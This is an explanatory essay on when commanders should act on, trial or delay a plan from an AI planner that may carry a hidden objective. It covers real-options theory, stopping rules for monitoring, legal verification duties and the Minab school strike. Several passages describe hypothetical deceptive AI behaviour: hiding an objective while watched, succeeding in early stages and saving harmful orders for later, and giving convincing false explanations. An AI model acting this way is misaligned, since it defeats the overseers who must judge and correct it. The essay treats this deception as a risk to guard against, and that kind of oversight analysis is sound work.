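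Fisher and Hanemann's example of dependent learning is oil off the coast of California. Nobody knows whether a structure under the seabed holds enough oil to be worth extracting until somebody drills an exploratory well. Research on the medicinal value of wild plants is independent learning, even if the prospect of development prompts it. They thought independent learning was often more relevant to conservation decisions, where the main uncertainty was usually about the environment.

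Examiners can also gather much of the evidence about an AI planner while the fleet stays in harbour. But only a landing will reveal how the enemy responds to one. And if the planner can tell an exercise from a war, examiners can't be sure how it behaves with real authority until it has some.

Suppose the only useful test is to let the AI run the supplies of one real convoy. The trial has no military value of its own and exposes the force to 5% of the possible loss, but it then gives the same results as the 60% test. The commander's credence in a hidden objective is 12%. Executing the whole plan now is worth −20. Holding back teaches nobody anything, so the commander uses the fallback, which is worth 0. The trial is worth:

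Expected harm from the trial = 0.12 × 45 = 5.4

Value of the later decision = 0.9 × 0.88 × 80 − 0.4 × 0.12 × 855 = 22.3

Value of the trial = 22.3 − 5.4 = 16.9

This reverses Arrow and Fisher's case for holding back, because a commander who holds back here gets no new information and drops a plan that a clear result would have justified. If examiners could run an equally good test in a laboratory, full waiting would be worth 20.2 and the commander would have no reason to risk the convoy. At a credence of 5%, the trial is worth about 49, so carrying out the plan at once is slightly better.

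The size of the trial also matters. Freeman assumed that any amount of development would provide all the information. Under that assumption, a government that starts only to learn should start as small as it can. Fisher and Hanemann note that an intermediate amount may be best if each further piece of development adds information, but less than the one before. Examiners should therefore ask how much they would learn from a second convoy that they did not learn from the first. They may learn nothing more if the planner hides its objective until it controls the whole network.

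### When a trial is worth its price

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* gives a rule for companies that can adopt AI fully, wait, or run a limited trial, or pilot. A pilot is better than waiting only if it adds more to the expected value of the later decision than it costs. The convoy meets this condition at a credence of 12%, since it costs 5.4 and raises the expected value of the later decision from 0 to 22.3.

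Such a benefit can come from the skill gained in a pilot, as in the paper's example. A firm's income from AI is its skill in using the technology multiplied by the power of the best available model, and full adoption costs 2. With a skill of 0.8, the firm profits from adopting later only if the model's power is above 2.5. A pilot that raises the firm's skill to 1.2 lowers that requirement to about 1.67, so adoption becomes worthwhile in more cases.

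Models have a power of 1 today. If the firm expects an average of 1.8 in the next period, the pilot adds about 0.22 to the value of the later decision, well above its price of 0.12. If the firm expects only 1.4, the pilot adds about 0.02, so waiting is better. The pilot is unnecessary if the firm expects 1.8 and a system installed today could absorb 80% of later improvements, because full adoption now is worth 0.36 and the pilot 0.12. If the system could absorb only 20%, full adoption would lose money.

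Gaurav Tewari, who wrote the paper, works at a firm that invests in AI, and he chose the numbers for illustration. The pilot in his paper makes a firm more skilled by a known amount, whereas the commander's trial of an AI planner is supposed to reveal something that nobody knows. Tewari lists the lack of uncertainty as a limitation and notes that a pilot that also provided information would be valuable for a second reason.

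The rule still applies to the port. A first stage may involve thousands of troops and go perfectly, but if its results could not change the order for the assault, only its military gain can justify it. Tewari also recommends stating in advance what would lead to full adoption and what would end the pilot, because without such conditions a trial can keep costing the firm money and never lead to a decision.

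### Limiting what the AI can influence

A commander can also limit the harm from a hidden objective without finding out whether the planner has one. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who must rely on an AI whose objective may be either to help or to do as much harm as possible. In its example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient it helps gains 1, treating any other patient loses 1, and leaving a patient untreated counts as 0. The decision-maker gives the AI one more fact about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how that fact relates to the need for treatment.

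In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this truthfully, and the average gain is 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are the same as in the best case, but the AI falsely reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and that nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the share of all patients that the decision-maker already knew needed treatment, so the decision-maker cannot detect the lie from the report. The decision-maker then treats the whole larger group, in which nobody needs treatment, and the average loss is 0.6 per patient.

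If the AI is given no facts, the best and worst results are both 0. If it is given a fact that singles out just under 20% of the patients, the best result is about 0.2 and the worst is about −0.2. Fudenberg and Liang call the set of best available combinations of best and worst results the efficient frontier. On this frontier, the decision-maker can improve the best result only by making the worst result worse.

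| What the AI can single out | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

If the decision-maker weights the worst result by the chance that the AI is hostile, they should trust the AI with the 40% when that chance is below one third, use the smaller group when it is between one third and one half, and exclude the AI when it is above one half.

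The size of the group the AI can single out limits the harm, because the AI's report has to agree with known facts. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the AI can single out only 10%. It can get all of that 10% treated wrongly. It cannot get the other 90% treated too, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, which would be 45% of all patients, and the decision-maker knows the figure is 30%. This protection is weaker when between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment. If half do and the AI can single out 1%, it can get either that 1% or the other 99% treated.

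The commander can apply the same principle by limiting what the AI's plan affects. The AI could direct the ships around the island, without access to the main supply network, while officers follow the fallback everywhere else. This protects the force whether or not the examiners' test works.

But harm to one patient does not spread to the others, whereas the orders in a campaign depend on one another, so 1% of them, in the right annex, could cause the whole loss of 900. The commander has to limit what the force could lose if every AI-written order in the first stage were hostile, which is harder than counting orders. Fudenberg and Liang's decision-maker also has reliable figures from past patients that the AI must agree with. No military staff has records of hundreds of similar attacks on ports, so an AI planning one has more room to mislead.

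### Plans that suffer from division

Some operations work only as a whole. The Allies could not have landed a third of their force in Normandy and then waited four days to decide about the rest. A pause also gives the enemy time. NATO warns that if both sides use it to rest and reinforce, the attacker may gain nothing or end up worse off. NATO doctrine also favours acting in many places at once where resources allow, partly to hide the main effort for as long as possible, but a small first stage may reveal it.

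In the port example, the enemy would learn from an attack on the island that the port was next. The delay already reduces the rest of the gain from 70 to 56. If the warning reduced it to below about 48, the commander would do better to hold everything back until the test. A raid on a different harbour might disguise the purpose of the attack. Alternatively, the commander could start with a less obvious step, such as moving supplies to a nearby base, which would bring less of the gain early but keep more of the surprise.

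A first stage can also be harder to abandon than expected. The test flags the planner 12.5% of the time, and the commander then has to return to the fallback with troops already on the island. If withdrawing them and repairing the fallback caused a loss of more than about 53, it would be better to wait before starting any of the plan. Commanders may also find it difficult to stop once soldiers have died for the island. If a commander would continue even after a flag, the value of the plan falls from 57 to 37.

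The most serious difficulty is that an AI with a hidden objective may expect the plan to be carried out in stages. It can make the early stages succeed and save its harmful orders for later, for the same reason that it behaves well on other low-stakes tasks. A commander who skips the test and treats the capture of the island as proof of the AI's good faith therefore does worse than one who carries out the whole plan at once.

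Alternatively, the AI could put its harmful orders in the first stage. If that stage carried half of the possible loss instead of 5%, the divided plan would be worth about 45, less than either acting or waiting. This is a particular danger if the staff asks the AI to rewrite its plan in stages, since the AI would then know which orders the force would carry out before the examiners reported. If officers divide a plan they do not understand, they may separate steps that work only together. They can reduce both risks by choosing the first stage themselves, asking the AI only whether the rest of the plan would still work, and checking that every unit in the first stage could fight on without the rest.

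## Deciding when to stop waiting

So far, the examiners at the port have reported on a fixed day, but evidence about an AI often arrives piecemeal. Examiners read the planner's working notes each morning, engineers trace one annex after another, and at any moment somebody may find an order that only a hidden objective could explain. The commander therefore has to keep deciding whether to wait another day.

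### A rule for waiting day by day

Suppose that examiners watching a planner with a hidden objective detect it at a constant rate, λ (lambda). If λ is 0.5 a day, they catch 39% of such planners within one day and 63% within two. The gain from a sound plan decays at a rate ρ (rho) of 0.05 a day, so it shrinks by 18% in four days. Suppose also, for now, that sound planners never cause a false alarm.

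Waiting one more hour has two effects. If the planner has a hidden objective, the examiners may catch it in that hour, which would save the commander the whole loss. If the planner is sound, the gain shrinks a little. The commander should therefore keep waiting as long as:

λ × credence × loss > ρ × (1 − credence) × current gain

At the start, the left side is 0.5 × 0.05 × 900 = 22.5 a day and the right side is 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75 a day, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Both sides then fall, but the left side falls faster, because each quiet day is evidence that the planner is sound. By Bayes' rule, after t quiet days:

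Odds of a hidden objective = (1/19) × e^(−0.5t)

Gain from a sound plan = 100 × e^(−0.05t)

Here e is about 2.718, and ln below is the natural logarithm. The two sides of the rule become equal, and the commander should stop waiting, when:

t = ln(22.5 ÷ 4.75) ÷ (0.5 − 0.05) = about 3.5 days

By then the credence has fallen to about 0.9% and the gain to 84. Seen from the start, this policy is worth:

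95 × e^(−0.05 × 3.46) − 45 × e^(−0.5 × 3.46) = 79.9 − 8.0 = 71.9

Executing at once is worth 50, and waiting for the 60% test is worth 50.4. The watch does better than the test because it catches 82% of bad planners by the time the commander stops waiting and never flags a sound one.

| Starting credence | Execute now | Best time to wait | Credence when waiting ends | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
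| 1% | 90 | None | 1% | 90 |
| 2% | 80 | 1.4 days | 1.0% | 82.4 |
| 5% | 50 | 3.5 days | 0.9% | 71.9 |
| 8% | 20 | 4.6 days | 0.9% | 65.9 |
| 12% | −20 | 5.6 days | 0.8% | 59.9 |
| 20% | −100 | 6.9 days | 0.8% | 50.9 |

If λ is zero, the left side of the rule is zero however large the loss, so waiting gains nothing. The commander should then execute the plan if the credence is below 10% and reject it if the credence is higher. The same is true whenever λ is smaller than ρ, because the gain shrinks faster than the suspicion does.

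The rule accounts only for the near future, so it suits evidence that arrives steadily. If a decisive report is due on Thursday and no evidence will arrive before then, λ is close to zero on Tuesday, and a commander who applied the rule that day would stop waiting too soon. The commander should instead compare waiting until Thursday with acting now, as with the 60% test.

### Planners that never betray themselves

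The table is too optimistic about high credences. At 20%, the commander would have rejected the plan rather than wait for the 60% test, but in the table a week of watching makes the plan worth executing. The table is based on the assumption that every bad planner eventually reveals itself, so a long enough wait without any warning sign can lower the credence to any level above zero.

A planner that recognises when examiners are watching may never reveal a hidden objective. Suppose that this is true of 40% of planners with hidden objectives, and that the rest reveal theirs at the same rate as before. If the commander's starting credence that the planner has a hidden objective is 5%, he or she should now stop waiting after 2.3 days instead of 3.5, when the credence is still about 3.0%. This policy is worth 58. Watching for longer would mostly confirm that planners already unlikely to have hidden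 objectives do not have them. If the starting credence is 20%, the commander should reject the plan, as with the one-time test.

False alarms also shorten the best wait. If examiners wrongly flag sound planners at a rate of 3% a day, and the commander drops every flagged plan, a sound plan in effect loses value at 8% a day instead of 5%. If every bad planner is detectable, the best wait is 2.6 days and is worth about 65.

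### Settling the terms beforehand

A commander does not need to find the best date exactly. In the base case, waiting two days is worth 69.4 and waiting five is worth 70.3, close to the best result of 71.9. But this also makes it easy to keep delaying. The first day beyond the best date loses only 0.8 and the second 1.8, so a commander who decides again each morning can usually justify one more day. Waiting more than about 13 days is worse than attacking at once.

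The staff should therefore fix the deadline before the watch begins and list the events that would change it. For example, if enemy reinforcements would make the gain decay at 20% a day from the start, the best wait would be about half a day. General unease on the last evening should not extend the deadline, because the credence already accounts for it.

Like the conditions for attacking the port after the island is captured, the evidence that would settle the matter needs to be in writing. Otherwise, officers can explain away a strange order if they favour the attack, or treat any oddity as proof of bad faith if they oppose it. The terms should name an engineer from outside the planning team to judge whether the operation needs the access that a strange order would give the planner.

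One named person should have the authority to order the attack and to cancel it, with a deputy in case communications fail. The examiners should report directly to that person, because a warning that first passes through the officers who have spent weeks preparing the attack may arrive late or weakened. The commander's superiors should also agree to the terms. Otherwise, a call from the capital could override those terms.

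### The raid on Osama bin Laden's compound

Governments have had to stop gathering evidence before their experts agreed. In August 2010, the CIA traced a courier who worked for Osama bin Laden to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It watched the compound for months and often saw a tall man walking in the yard, but it never got a clear enough image of his face to identify him.

By the spring of 2011, officials' estimates of the chance that the man was bin Laden ranged from about 40% to 95%. Late in April, a new group of analysts looked for weaknesses in the case. Their estimates were lower, roughly 40% to 60%, so the review did not bring agreement. The analysts had largely the same facts but differed over how far to trust circumstantial evidence after the mistake over Iraq's weapons. President Barack Obama concluded the chance was about fifty-fifty and approved a raid on 29 April.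 Navy commandos found and killed bin Laden in the early hours of 2 May, local time.

By then, λ in the stopping rule had fallen close to zero. More weeks of watching the same yard would probably have produced more pictures of the same man. Meanwhile, more people were learning the secret, and the commandos wanted a moonless night, so a missed chance would delay them by about a month. The officials needed to resolve their differing estimates only if the raid was a good idea at 95% and a bad one at 40%.

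Bin Laden's presence does not prove that the 95% estimate was the best one, since a fair coin also lands heads half the time. The case also differs from the port because commandos who reached the compound would soon know whether he was there, and could leave if he was not. A commander who captures a port with an AI's plan might still not know whether the AI had a hidden objective.

### Leaders' questions about AI advice

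Leaders may hesitate over an AI's plan even if nobody has told them to wait. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a simulation of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, run at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. Experts on technology and the region were asked to respond, and were offered an AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

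The experts immediately asked about the system behind the assistant. Before they would trust it at all, they wanted to know why it recommended each action. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. The AI gave them one more source of advice to assess, which may have slowed the decision rather than speeding it up.

This was a discussion among experts about an imaginary assistant, so it is weak evidence of what a president would do with a real one that had been right for two years. Chivvis and Kavanagh also describe the opposite danger, that a group may converge on the AI's view because nobody wants to contradict it. One participant compared having the AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, there. Chivvis and Kavanagh think training and earlier experience with the system could determine which way a group leans.

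Either reaction can take the place of the examination that a delay is meant to allow. Asking an opaque planner to explain itself takes time, but λ may be close to zero throughout, because a planner with a hidden objective can also give a good explanation. If leaders are going to hesitate for two days anyway, they should have examiners working during that time.

Chivvis and Kavanagh also expect the agency that builds the AI to gain influence over the decision. A defence ministry that owns the AI, employs the people who examine it and wants the operation to go ahead would control most of what the leader hears. That is a reason to choose at least some of the examiners from outside the ministry.

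### Inputs that are mostly guesses

Some critics doubt that anyone should make such calculations. Borison (2003) complains in *Real Options Analysis* that methods for valuing real options rest on assumptions that their advocates rarely state and that sometimes contradict one another. In Borison's example, a firm could buy and develop a gas field for $175 million, or pay $20 million for the right to do so two years later.

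One common method is to find shares whose price moves with the value of the gas field. The closest match is a company with twelve times the field's reserves, so the analyst values the field at a twelfth of the company, or $157 million. A standard formula for share options then gives a value of $19 million for the right to wait. On these figures, the firm should buy neither the field nor the right to wait. But the right to wait is worth only $1 million less than its price, and there is little reason to believe that the value of one gas field follows that of one company. In another version of the method, analysts replace market data with their own estimates but keep essentially the same assumptions.

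The port calculation does not use market prices or a formula for share options, so it avoids the problem of finding a match. The complaint about personal estimates still applies, because the credence, the loss and the rate at which planners betray themselves are all guesses. A result of 71.9 looks more exact than any of them. The staff should therefore tell the commander how much each guess could change before the advice would change.

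| Input | Value assumed | Waiting is better than executing at once if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which bad planners betray themselves | 50% a day | Above 10.6% a day |
| Decay of the gain | 5% a day | Below 23.7% a day |
| Credence in a hidden objective | 5% | Above 1.1% |
| Loss from a hidden objective | 900 | Above 190 |

Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their assumed values. Any single input would have to be wrong by a factor of more than four to change the advice to wait for at least a short time. But smaller errors in several inputs could together change it. If bad planners reveal themselves at 20% a day and the gain decays at 10% a day, the commander should attack at once, even though neither figure alone would change the advice. The staff should therefore also test combinations, especially those that a hidden objective or an active enemy would make likely.

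These break-even values help because people can often judge whether a quantity is above a threshold even when they cannot estimate it. An examiner may have no idea whether λ is 0.3 or 0.6 but still be confident that a day of work would catch more than one bad planner in ten. An examiner who is unsure even of that at least knows which question the decision depends on.

### Very large losses

If the possible loss is very large, it may seem obvious that the commander should wait. Suppose the loss at the port is 9,000 instead of 900. With a credence of 5%:

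Execute now = 95 − 0.05 × 9,000 = −355

Wait for the 60% test = 68.4 − 0.020 × 9,000 = −111.6

Waiting is much better than attacking, but both are worse than the fallback, so the commander should reject the plan. If the loss exceeds 3,420, even a clear result on this test would not justify executing the plan. Waiting would then only postpone the rejection and keep examiners from other work.

Whether to wait or reject the plan depends on how strong the evidence could become. If every bad planner could be detected, at a rate of 50% a day, the commander could wait about 8.6 days, until the probability that the planner was bad was tiny. The plan would then be worth about 56, even with a possible loss of 9,000. If more than about one in eight bad planners could never be detected, rejecting the plan would be better. Some models recognise tests so well that few examiners could promise to miss fewer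 than one in eight.

This reasoning can also go too far. A staff that imagines an unlimited loss will reject every plan from an AI, whatever the credence, and could reject every plan from a human for the same reason. The fallback may also carry some chance of disaster, such as losing the war. The staff has to compare the extra danger from the AI's plan with the danger the plan would remove.

### Options that nobody would use

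*Pilot Early, Commit Late* warns that an option needs a real decision at the end. This point comes from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who made it in 2004.

Commanders can judge whether to wait by estimating how likely they are to act on a warning. A commander might ignore a flag from the 60% test, perhaps because allies are already at sea. Waiting is worth 50.4 if the commander would obey a flag and 31 if not, while executing at once is worth 50, so the delay is worthwhile only if the commander is at least 98% likely to obey. With the continuous watch, some delay is worthwhile even if the commander would act on a discovery only a quarter of the time, because the watch is much more useful at the start.

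Adner and Levinthal raise a strong objection to delays that people adopt to look careful. It does not defeat the argument for waiting, because a commander can make sure the later decision is a real choice. The force can keep the fallback ready, and the government can tell allies that the date is conditional.

### The legal duty to check an attack

The law requires some precautions whatever the calculation shows. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and must not launch an attack that they expect to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, they must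 cancel or suspend the attack. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats the duty to verify as customary law, which binds the United States anyway.

How much checking is feasible depends on the time and resources available. An officer under fire can check less than one choosing among fixed buildings months before a war. The duty continues after approval, so a commander who was right to stop waiting for news about the AI may still have to halt an individual strike.

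These duties apply whatever the AI's motives are. An attack on a school is just as unlawful if the planner made an honest mistake, and a plan with a hidden objective could consist entirely of lawful strikes. The staff therefore has to check both the AI's motives and the lawfulness of the strikes. A high expected gain may justify ordering the port plan at a credence of 3%, but the staff must still verify a warehouse that the plan marks for destruction.

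An opaque plan makes some of this checking harder. To decide whether expected civilian deaths would be excessive, an officer has to judge what military advantage the strike would bring. If the AI's plan includes destroying a bridge and nobody on the staff can explain how that helps to take the port, the officer has little to weigh against those deaths. Attacks on warships at sea may not raise this difficulty. But if a strike is likely to kill civilians and the staff cannot explain its advantage, they have good reason to leave it out of the plan.

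Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that fast systems will gradually change what armies regard as feasible. They cite reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the Iran war, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a single officer reviewing every target would have 3.6 seconds for each. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A larger staff could take longer over each target, so the speed of the AI does not by itself make an attack unlawful. But an army that chooses to generate targets faster than its people can check them has a weak claim that checking was not feasible.

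### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

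The UN mission attributed the strike to the United States, and a preliminary American military inquiry reportedly found that US forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

Their accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base, but between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off and became a school, with a sports field painted on the ground. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed it as part of the base. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that an analyst had reportedly questioned the listing as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating the school as a target. Three sources told CNN that,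 for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings in the targeting software itself to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

AI's role is less clear. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the internal review said that Maven had included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

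An earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cites former officers and others familiar with the campaign. They said the base had probably been on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find moving or unknown targets. Albergotti argues that an AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI was at fault, and that Claude, which works with Maven, does not directly create targets.

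These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People could have made the original error years before the war, and Maven could have passed it on in a form that looked fresh and reliable. Woodcock and Dorsey take this view, arguing that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but turned it into a strike faster, leaving less time to check it. That is plausible, but without the Pentagon's report, outsiders can't tell whether a slower staff would have caught the mistake. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision, but a person can approve a recommendation without examining it.

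Lawyers also disagree about how serious the breach was. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports the same finding about American conduct in the war more generally. Just Security argued that failing to verify the target broke the duty to take precautions, but that a war crime requires intent, which a mistake based on old records would not show. It considered dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. The later reports of ignored warnings weaken the part of its analysis that relied on there being no sign that anyone had warned the commanders.

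Nothing published suggests that an AI at Minab had a hidden objective. The case matters for the timing of attacks because waiting would have had so little downside. A school building does not move, so delay would hardly have reduced the gain from striking this target, and a short search could have revealed the error. Spending ten minutes checking each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day would have taken 20 officers little more than eight hours, and they could have done most of that work before the war. Surprise may have been a reason to strike the naval base that morning, but it was not a reason to leave a decade-old record unchecked.

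Central Command has since strengthened its reviews, and the Pentagon and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, the system can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the military's main databases. At Minab, officials reportedly had warnings and went ahead anyway, so the new flags will help only if someone has the authority and time to hold a strike until an analyst has checked them.
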